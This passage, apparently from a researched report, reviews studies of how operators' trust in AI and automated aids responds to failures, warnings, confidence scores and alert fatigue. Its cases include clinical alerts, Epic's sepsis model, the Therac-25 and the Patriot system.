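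For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong and the next ones were correct. The other half saw only correct diagnoses, either five or 20 of them. At the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen it fail before followed the wrong advice (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Everyone had received the same warning that the aid could fail, so the difference came from seeing it fail.

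Among students in the longer sessions, trust dropped sharply after the early failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure. These students also looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group, but didn't take significantly longer to decide.

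A second failure reduced trust less than the first, perhaps because the students had less trust left to lose or because they no longer expected the aid to be perfect. Raeth and Reising added a measure of danger and a longer memory to the trust equation, and their version predicts that pilots' trust would fall lower the second time. That prediction came from a computer simulation, not from pilots, so the students' ratings are better evidence, although a spacecraft game is much less frightening than combat.

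Eleven students followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis. Six of them hadn't looked at every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem not to have taken in what they saw, and the fifth apparently noticed the contradiction and believed the aid anyway.

More checking can prevent only the errors that come from incomplete checks. Earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues (2008) showed that operators who saw failures during training were less complacent with the aid afterwards. But in that series of studies, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a surprising wrong diagnosis. In some cases, up to half of these participants had looked at all the information they needed, so anyone reviewing a log of their clicks would conclude that they had been careful.

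The effect of seeing a failure may also wear off. Two students who had seen an early failure still followed the final wrong diagnosis, and both were in the longer session, where it came after 20 correct diagnoses. Two people are far too few to establish a pattern, but a hospital could reasonably repeat the training rather than assume that one bad experience will keep staff alert for years.

Distrust helped the students in the spacecraft study but cost people money in the betting game, mainly because only the students could check what the system told them. They could look at a tank level if they doubted a diagnosis, while bettors who doubted an answer to a question about invented facts could only bet less or guess. Showing operators a system's failures should therefore help more when deployers also give them a quick way to check its work.

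Hospitals can't easily replace such training by hiring naturally vigilant people. Lee and See cite a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Gawron reviews a 2001 study of 40 students in which the high scorers did worse. Because these results conflict, the questionnaire is a poor way to choose who should supervise a system.

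### Clinicians and people who receive advice

There is much less evidence on how clinicians react to failures over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 measured trust explicitly. Of these, 41 asked people to rate their trust or answer questions about it, 17 observed what people did, and 6 measured whether their trust matched the AI's accuracy (some studies used more than one method). Most of the review's evidence on trust after a failure is therefore about what clinicians said, which may differ from what they did.

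Some clinicians accepted wrong advice, and others dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use the system. In two studies from 2025, one simulating intensive care and the other about radiography, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the AI's performance stayed within expected bounds. Clinicians seem to accept a 5% error rate more easily as a statistic than as a wrong answer about their own patient. Most of the studies in the review were short, so they can't show whether trust would have returned after a month of good results.

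Strong and colleagues recommend that systems encourage clinicians to reason independently before they see the AI's recommendation. That could help with the kind of error that people missed despite careful checking in the spacecraft study, because someone who has already written down their own interpretation will find it harder to overlook a contradiction.

Patients and clients can also see failures. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the version, an AI assistant then caught the mistake automatically, the AI found it when the adviser asked it to check, or the adviser found it alone in a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

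Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake, with or without AI. Without AI, trust averaged 84.6 out of 100 if there was no mistake and 63.9 if there was one. When the adviser used the AI to check, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. Willingness to use the adviser again fell least when the AI checked automatically, but the differences between the versions weren't statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out modest ones.

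Trust in the AI didn't rise significantly when it caught the mistake. If this holds more widely, catching mistakes may do little to build trust that could offset a later failure. The study doesn't test that, because its AI was always right and participants had little information to judge it by. The results also suggest that letting clients see the software correct them could harm professionals, so some may prefer to check its advice in private.

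### Apologies, explanations and later performance

Developers can try to regain trust after a failure by having the system apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. Studies of these strategies have had inconsistent results. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) attributes this inconsistency to a lack of theory and points to differences in when researchers measure trust, how often the system attempts a repair, and how busy the person is. An apology could therefore seem much more effective if researchers ask about trust immediately afterwards than if they ask ten tasks later.

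Trust is harder to repair with words after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made several mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Denials were the least effective, and the other three had similar effects.

Some evidence suggests that good performance after a failure helps restore trust. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI-assisted advice by Han and Ko, in which obvious errors caused sharp drops in trust that later corrections partly repaired. Similarly, trust in the pasteurisation experiments rose again as the automation worked properly. But good performance alone may not be enough. In the betting game, people's bets had hardly recovered after 45 questions with useful confidence scores.

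Explanations can make things worse. In the clinical review, 53 studies looked at explanations or displays of uncertainty. Many found that these improved understanding or accuracy, but 22 found that the format mattered, with some explanations adding to clinicians' mental load or leading them to rely on the AI too much. These explanations mostly accompanied ordinary outputs rather than apologies for failures, but a fluent account of what went wrong carries the same risk, because it could reassure an operator even if the fault is still there.

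An apology doesn't help operators predict when a system will fail again. If DeepMind's original system had mistakenly sent home patients with Spectralis scans, an apology and a promise to fix the problem would have given clinicians little reason to trust the next referral. They could have worked out which referrals to doubt from an explanation that the network had never trained on Spectralis scans. Once the developer had retrained the network, the clinic could have run the new version on its old Spectralis scans and had clinicians compare the referrals with the patients' outcomes. The clinicians could then have regained trust in the system on those scans before relying on it for patient care.

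## Does telling operators about failure modes improve their decisions?

Suppose common cases make up 80% of an operator's work, and an AI system is right on 90% of those but only 40% of the rest. Working alone, the operator is right on 70% of both kinds. If she always follows the AI, she is right on 80% of all cases (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%). If she always ignores it, she is right on 70%. If she knows the cases where the AI is weak and uses her own judgement only on those, she is right on 86%, which is better than she or the AI would do alone.

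That assumes she recognises every weak case. If she recognises half of them and never mistakes a common case for a weak one, she gets 83%. Wrongly doubting the AI on a common case is also costly, because she swaps an answer that is 90% likely to be right for one that is 70% likely. Compared with always following the AI, her accuracy changes by:

(share of weak cases × share of them she recognises × her advantage on them) − (share of common cases × share of them she wrongly doubts × the AI's advantage on them)

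If she recognises all the weak cases, she gains 0.2 × 1 × 30 = 6 percentage points. If she also doubts a quarter of the common cases, she loses 0.8 × 0.25 × 20 = 4 points and ends up at 82%. If she doubts three-eighths of the common cases, she loses the whole 6-point gain.

Telling an operator about a failure mode can therefore improve her accuracy only if she can recognise the cases it affects and is more accurate than the AI on them. If she too were right on only 40% of those cases, the warning wouldn't help her choose between her answer and the AI's, although she might decide to ask a colleague.

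### Which failures people can recognise

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how the pattern of a system's errors affects people's ability to learn when it will be wrong. Participants checked objects on a simulated production line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned them 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost them 16 cents. They could instead press a button that worked out the answer but earned them nothing, so accepting the advice made sense only if it was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so participants had little to learn except when Marvin made mistakes.

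Participants earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since any of these might have caused the failures.

How consistently Marvin failed also mattered. When a version failed on 70%, 85% or all of the objects in the problem group and never on others, participants got better at choosing when to accept its advice, though more slowly when the failures were less regular. When a version failed on 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else, only about half of participants made the better choice, and they barely improved.

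The pay may have contributed to this. Outside the problem group, participants earned 4 cents each time they accepted advice from the consistent versions, but only 1 cent on average from the version with errors everywhere (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). They had little reason to accept that version's advice rather than press the button. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

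The eye-scan system's Spectralis failure occurred under a simple condition, but the errors weren't consistent. A clinician would have seen good and bad referrals from both makes of scanner and might have needed a long time to work out the pattern from experience, which makes a warning more valuable.

Such learning can be slow. In Bansal and colleagues' study, an AI called Marvin failed on small circles. One participant learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to realise that colour didn't matter. A one-sentence warning might have prevented most of those losses, but the researchers didn't test one. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research since then has compared different patterns of AI errors.

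### Warnings on individual cases

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested warnings with 225 people recruited online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone and another had help from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and also saw a note whenever a case was of a type the AI handled badly. For example, participants might read that the AI was right on only 20% of such cases, or that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

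The researchers simulated the AI's answers so they could control its errors. Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of the five items in one group where it was weak and one of the five in the other.

| Task | Weak cases | Overall accuracy with AI and notes, compared with no AI | Effect of the notes on weak cases, compared with AI alone |
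|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | About 14 points higher | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | About 8 points higher | Better on woodpeckers, no significant difference on wrens |

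People given the notes weren't significantly more accurate overall than the AI alone in any of the tasks, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The clearest evidence that the notes helped comes from the woodpeckers. People could tell the two kinds apart by themselves, but did worse when they saw the AI's answer without a warning. The notes brought their accuracy back up. A note marked each case where the AI was weak, and people knew more than the AI about those cases.

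In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time without help and corrected the AI's mistakes without any notes, so there was little left to improve.

The reviews were harder. People working alone were right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes failed to improve accuracy on the weak reviews because participants didn't know whether to override the AI. But each review was either genuine or fake, so if the AI was right on 20% of the reviews with many exclamation marks, the opposite answer was right on 80%. Participants could have done very well on those reviews by reversing the AI every time, and they evidently didn't. A note that told them to do so might have worked better. (In practice, a developer who knew this would reverse the output itself.)

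The notes may have had a useful side effect on ordinary reviews. People with the AI alone scored roughly 14 points higher than people without it, and people with the AI and the notes scored about 20 points higher, but the difference between the two groups with AI wasn't statistically significant. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that linking the AI's errors to a few well-defined groups of reviews made it seem more dependable on the rest. The two groups' ratings of how much they trusted the AI didn't differ significantly either.

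People needed practice to benefit even from notes on the specific case. In the review task, those with notes started out about as accurate as those with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review.

The experiment's design also favored warnings, because they were right far more often than most real warnings would be. The AI was wrong on seven of the ten items with notes, so participants quickly saw that the notes were worth reading.

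### Training people on a system's weak spots

Operators can also learn about failures before they start work. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a training course automatically. They first had 25 people look for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with and without an AI's help. An algorithm then searched for clusters of similar photographs on which people wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI. A language model described each cluster, for example as highways at night, and revised the description using photographs that didn't fit it.

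This produced ten rules about when to use the AI's answer and when to ignore it. New participants took a short lesson on each rule, in which they judged a photograph, learned whether they and the AI had been right, read the rule and looked through similar photographs. They then repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

People who had taken the lessons were right on 82.6% of the photographs when using the AI, compared with 77.2% for people who used it without the lessons. The AI alone was right on 79.0%, and people working alone on 78.5%. The improvement in accuracy was only just statistically significant, with about 50 people in each group. The trained group was also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8.

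Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a model card. All participants saw a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its results on groups where it did unusually well or badly. Those who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it. But since nobody used the AI without seeing the card, the experiment can't show whether the card affected how well they did.

It is also unclear how much the written rules contributed to the trained group's improvement. Another group, which never saw descriptions, practised with feedback on photographs that a different algorithm had chosen. They were right on 80.4%, and the difference of about two points between the two groups could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may account for much of the benefit, as it did for the students who saw the spacecraft aid fail.

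Mozannar and colleagues also tried displaying the rules on screen, next to the photographs they applied to. People who saw the rules without taking the lessons were right on 81.4%, which wasn't significantly better than the untrained group. People who had both the lessons and the on-screen rules were right on 79.9% and slowed down to 7.6 seconds. Unlike Cabrera and colleagues' notes, the rules also included advice on when to rely on the AI, so people had more to read and a smaller share of it was warnings.

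In a second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The lessons made no difference to accuracy, which was 74.4% with them and 75.0% without. People working alone got 52.8% right and the AI got 72.9%, so people would often have done worse by ignoring it.

Some of the rules were also too broad to be useful. One recommendation was to ignore the AI on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which could describe almost any question in the test. People who saw only the recommendations answered 69.8% of questions correctly and took about six seconds longer per question, although the drop in accuracy could have been due to chance.

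### Explaining the system in general

Some disclosures explain how a system works or why it fails, without identifying particular cases. Dzindolet and colleagues tested one in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had heard why it might err trusted and relied on it more than those who had not.

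The explanation increased reliance even when that reliance wasn't warranted, which makes the result less reassuring for developers who worry that disclosure will put operators off. Knowing why a system sometimes fails can make its failures seem excusable without necessarily helping operators recognise the next one. An explanation is more useful if it also implies which cases to doubt, as the explanation about the eye-scan system's training data did.

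Information about a system can also change people's beliefs about it more than their behavior. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system gave users a more accurate idea of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of an aid for telling friend from foe in combat, however, people who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more than people who didn't.

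A recent experiment found only weak effects even on beliefs. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the assessment's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each assessment, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. They didn't diagnose the lesions or decide whether to follow the AI, so the study measured their judgements of the assessments, not their reliance on them.

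Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One had no example assessments, while others had confident examples, unconfident ones or one of each. The fifth had both kinds and also disclosed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's assessment.

The researchers then compared each person's ratings with several measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases that person saw. People who learned of the limitation differed significantly from people who saw no examples in three of six such comparisons for case-by-case trust ratings, and in four of six for accuracy estimates. Ventura and colleagues describe these differences as inconsistent. They don't report a significant difference between people who learned of the limitation and people who saw the same kinds of example without the warning, so the examples may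 have mattered as much as the warning.

The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance, and the introduction explained about 3% more. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with individual cases matters more than advance information.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. If everyone rated every assessment 70 out of 100, people whose cases the AI got 70% right would seem perfectly calibrated, while people whose cases it got 50% right would be off by 20 points, even if nobody had noticed anything about the cases. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation, only slightly more than the 5.4% explained by the introduction.

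The limitation was also hard to act on, because participants saw one fixed version of each image and couldn't tell whether a small rotation would have changed the assessment. They never learned which assessments were right, which may explain why their calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases. The study is good evidence that a general statement about fragility does little for lay users, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from warning them about cases they can recognise.

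### Disclaimers, confidence scores and expressions of doubt

The most common warning on language models is a general statement that the AI can make mistakes. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging people from following a language model too readily. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam or estimated quantities from pictures, saw the model's advice and then answered again. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not help people judge when to rely on the advice.

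The general warning in the spacecraft experiment didn't stop some students from following a wrong diagnosis either. A confidence score can be more useful than a general warning because it varies from one answer to the next, but only if it is accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of inaccurate scores. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time throughout, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

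In the first experiment, with 126 people, only about a quarter of those with an overconfident or underconfident AI noticed the problem. In the second, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither. These participants also learned whether they had been right on each of ten practice photographs, and how accurate the AI had been. About three-quarters then identified the problem correctly.

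| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, without / with warning and feedback | Gain in accuracy from the AI, without / with warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% / 44.9% | 6.5 / 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% / 58.8% | 11.9 / 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% / 46.1% | 7.2 / 8.0 points |

People who were told the AI was overconfident adopted its advice much less often than people who weren't told, but the AI improved both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. Those who were told rejected more of its correct advice as well as more of its wrong advice. Telling people that the AI was underconfident didn't significantly change what they did, although it should have encouraged them to follow the AI more. They also trusted its predictions less than people who weren't told.

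The wording of the warning may have been part of the problem. To explain overconfidence, Li and colleagues gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The AI in the experiment was overconfident by only 10 points. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from its average confidence of 80% would have concluded that it was right 60% of the time, less often than people working alone (65%). The feedback on the ten practice photographs should have corrected this, but ten cases aren't many. A warning that included the size of the error might have worked better.

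Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also compares two separate experiments. But people whose AI had accurate confidence scores received the same kind of feedback and kept trusting the AI, so seeing its mistakes probably doesn't fully explain the distrust.

Language models can also express doubt in words. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers included first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with those answers less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

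In a real product, expressions of doubt help operators only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal estimate of its own accuracy, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

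A model that added "I'm not sure" to every answer would lose this advantage, because the phrase would become another disclaimer. A model that gives wrong answers without expressing doubt is worse, because that would encourage people to accept them. Confident errors did similar damage in the betting game.

### When a warning lowers all reliance

The operator in the opening example shows why general warnings often fail to improve decisions. If a disclaimer makes her ignore the AI on a roughly random 30% of cases, her accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, because the AI is better than she is on average. She also follows fewer wrong answers, so the disclaimer would look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance.

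A warning tends to have this effect when it doesn't identify the weak cases or describes them so loosely that they seem to be everywhere. The same can happen when people treat one fault as a sign of others. Li and colleagues' participants had good reason to distrust the overconfident AI's scores, but they also became more doubtful of its answers, which were as accurate as ever. It might still be reasonable to suspect other faults after learning of one.

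The effect of a warning also depends on what operators do when they doubt the system. If an operator can look up the right answer, extra caution takes more time but doesn't make her less accurate. Suppose she checks 20% of cases and always gets those right. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 84% if she picks them at random, and to 92% for the same amount of work if she picks the cases where the system is weak. A general warning can therefore be worthwhile where checking is quick, but a specific one is still much better.

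Lower reliance on the system, even when it is right, may also be acceptable if wrongly following it does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it. It is probably worthwhile for a pharmacist to check a hundred correct doses by hand to catch one fatal error. The studies mostly count every mistake equally, so their accuracy figures can't be used to judge whether a warning is worth having in such a job.

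### What the studies support and leave open

The evidence best supports disclosures that give a condition the operator can recognise in the case at hand. The woodpecker notes gave such a condition, but the exam-question rule, which covered subjects from algebra to public relations, did not. Simple conditions are easier to learn, and software can sometimes identify the cases where the AI is weak for the operator.

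Practice with feedback also has good support, both from the traffic-light lessons and from the experiments in which people saw a system fail. The evidence is weaker for telling people how to respond to a failure mode. Cabrera and colleagues' review task suggests that people don't always work this out from an error rate, but it didn't test whether explicit instructions would help. The evidence is also weaker for telling people how well the system does on ordinary cases. This should keep a warning from making people rely less on the system in every case, but none of these experiments compared the same warning with and without that figure.

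Most of the participants were members of the public doing short online tasks for small payments. Cabrera and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes and Ventura and colleagues' about 34. A radiologist might recognise more of an AI's mistakes than these participants did, and replace them with better answers. She might also have already noticed the failure, in which case a warning would add little.

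She would also have to remember the warning for months, through thousands of cases that the system got right. None of these experiments shows whether she would still act on it by then, or whether she would stop once a new version of the system had fixed the fault. The participants also learned about a dozen weak spots at most, in tasks where each answer was right or wrong. Someone supervising a coding agent has to judge a long series of actions, and the system card may describe many more failures.

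## When do operators bypass a system, and when are they right to?

The experiments on warnings lasted minutes or hours, but nurses and programmers may see the same kind of warning dozens of times a day for years. Many eventually stop responding. Whether that is a mistake depends largely on how often the warnings are correct. Even a fairly accurate system can raise mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

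Suppose an alarm screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous condition. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it goes off for 18 of the 20 patients who have the condition. Its specificity is also 90%, so it stays silent for 90% of the 980 who don't and goes off for the other 98. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, about 16%, are real.

Few of the alarms are real because there are 49 healthy patients for every sick one. Perfect sensitivity would add just two real alarms and raise the share only to 17%. Raising specificity to 98% would cut false alarms from 98 to about 20 and raise the share to about 48%.

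The original alarm is still useful. A patient who sets it off is about eight times as likely to be sick as the average patient, and a patient who doesn't has about a 0.2% chance of being sick. But a nurse who responds to it will mostly find nothing wrong. In nearly one in five runs of ten alarms, she won't find a single sick patient.

She also pays for every check. If each one takes five minutes, 116 checks take nearly ten hours, or 32 minutes for each sick patient she finds. With 98% specificity, it would be about ten minutes. A check is worth making if:

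chance that the alarm is real × harm prevented if it is > cost of the check

Saving a life is worth half an hour of checking, so by this rule the nurse should check every alarm, but she may not have the ten hours that would take. If she has time for 40 checks and picks alarms at random, she will find about 6 of the 18 sick patients. A system with 98% specificity would raise only 38 alarms, so she could check them all and find all 18. Even if that system had a sensitivity of just 70%, she would find 14. A less sensitive system can therefore save more patients if it raises few enough alarms for staff to check them all.

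The pressure to skip checks is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the nurse loses the five minutes immediately and may never hear what a check prevented. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) reports replies from 110 primary care doctors at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, a large American health organisation. Eighty per cent said they were less likely to accept alerts when they were behind schedule, and 84% were at least 20 minutes behind some, most or all of the time.

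### What override rates show

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, unsafe doses and drugs that interact. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts. Clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers who later checked patients' records judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

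A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the advice is bad. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, found both in the same clinics. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients with poor kidney function at similar rates (77.4% and 78.0%), but reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. That comes to about 60 inappropriate overrides per 1,000 allergy alerts and nearly 690 per 1,000 kidney alerts.

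The reviewers' judgements are less reliable than the override counts. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% in one study to 95% in another, probably because the studies differed in their reviewers' criteria and choice of alerts as well as in what doctors did. Still, five of the 23 studies examined harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues report that inappropriate overrides increased it in all five.

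An alert can do some good even if clinicians often override it. Sittig and colleagues describe earlier studies at Kaiser in which alerts about unsuitable medicines reduced the share of patients receiving those medicines by roughly 10% to 20% after a year, although doctors still ignored or overrode many alerts.

It is more worrying when people override serious alerts as often as trivial ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, of which clinicians overrode 98.9%. They still overrode 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, so severity seems to have made almost no difference to what they did. Many of these overrides may have been safe, since allergy records are often out of date and patients may since have taken the drug without trouble.

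Clinicians were much more selective in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. These alerts appeared when a doctor ordered certain painkillers for a patient whose genes slow the body's breakdown of them. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 4% for those who hadn't. Having tolerated a drug before doesn't guarantee that the next course will be safe, but it is information about that particular patient. Clinicians were also more likely to accept alerts for patients with the slowest breakdown.

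All these figures are for software alerts. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) recommend treating alarms from bedside monitors separately, because they come from sensors and call for different responses. A loose sensor, for example, needs a different remedy from an outdated allergy list.

### Epic's sepsis model

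Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), the best-known outside test, covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

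The model's AUROC was 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, so a hospital that studied the developer's figures would have expected a much better model than its nurses got. Later outside tests varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83.

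One likely cause was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some of the model's correct alerts would have come too late to be much use, and a nurse would have lost nothing by ignoring them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had trained it locally. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

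| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold score | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had less than half Michigan's sepsis rate, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because the model's specificity was much higher there. The thresholds also differ so much that one hospital can't safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have had fewer alerts but caught less than 60% of its cases.

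With the first version, only 7% to 14% of flagged patients had sepsis, so the update roughly doubled the share of correct flags. Staff still had a lot to check, because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes and a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Over the patient's whole stay, the number fell to between 4 and 8. A nurse who expects each alert to mean imminent sepsis will soon decide that the model is useless, but one who uses it to choose which patients to watch more closely may find it helpful.

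Epic also advises against relying on the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis under those conditions. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff therefore shouldn't take the absence of an alert in that first hour as reassurance. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

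By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Ignoring the first version's alerts is easier to defend than ignoring the second's, so a nurse needs to know which version her hospital runs. If she learned to dismiss the old alerts and the new ones look the same on her screen, she may keep dismissing them, because trust can be slow to return after earlier failures.

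### Therac-25 and the Patriot shootdowns

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

When something went wrong, the machine displayed the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. Many of these faults only paused the machine, and the operator could continue the treatment by pressing one key. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 malfunctions on some days, mostly for doses that were too low. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them. She had also been told in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually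 impossible.

In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one planned. The operator continued, as she had after many other pauses. The patient had already received an enormous overdose, and the beam then hit him again. AECL later explained that the code meant a dose had been either too high or too low.

A manual that explained the error code and told operators to check the patient before continuing might have prevented the second exposure. It couldn't have prevented the first, because the code appeared only after the beam had fired. AECL also couldn't have documented the underlying fault, because it didn't yet know about it. After a second patient received an overdose, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced the fault and found that it depended on how quickly the operator edited the treatment settings.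 Clearer error codes also wouldn't have made up for the hardware safeguards that earlier machines had, which AECL had replaced with software.

The Patriot case is almost the reverse, because the crews relied on a system they should have doubted. Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and can fire at them automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

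Misclassification was a known failure mode of Patriot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the system for the US Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that it had shown up in earlier operational tests, and that the Army hadn't dealt with it adequately in the software or in training. A Defense Science Board task force found in its *Patriot System Performance* report (2005) that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

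The same report describes a setting in which false alarms were almost bound to happen. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If the system had classified each flight once and mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have mislabelled about four friendly aircraft, and nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. That error rate is invented, and most aircraft probably came within range more than once, but the example shows that even a very low error rate would have done little to reassure the pilots.

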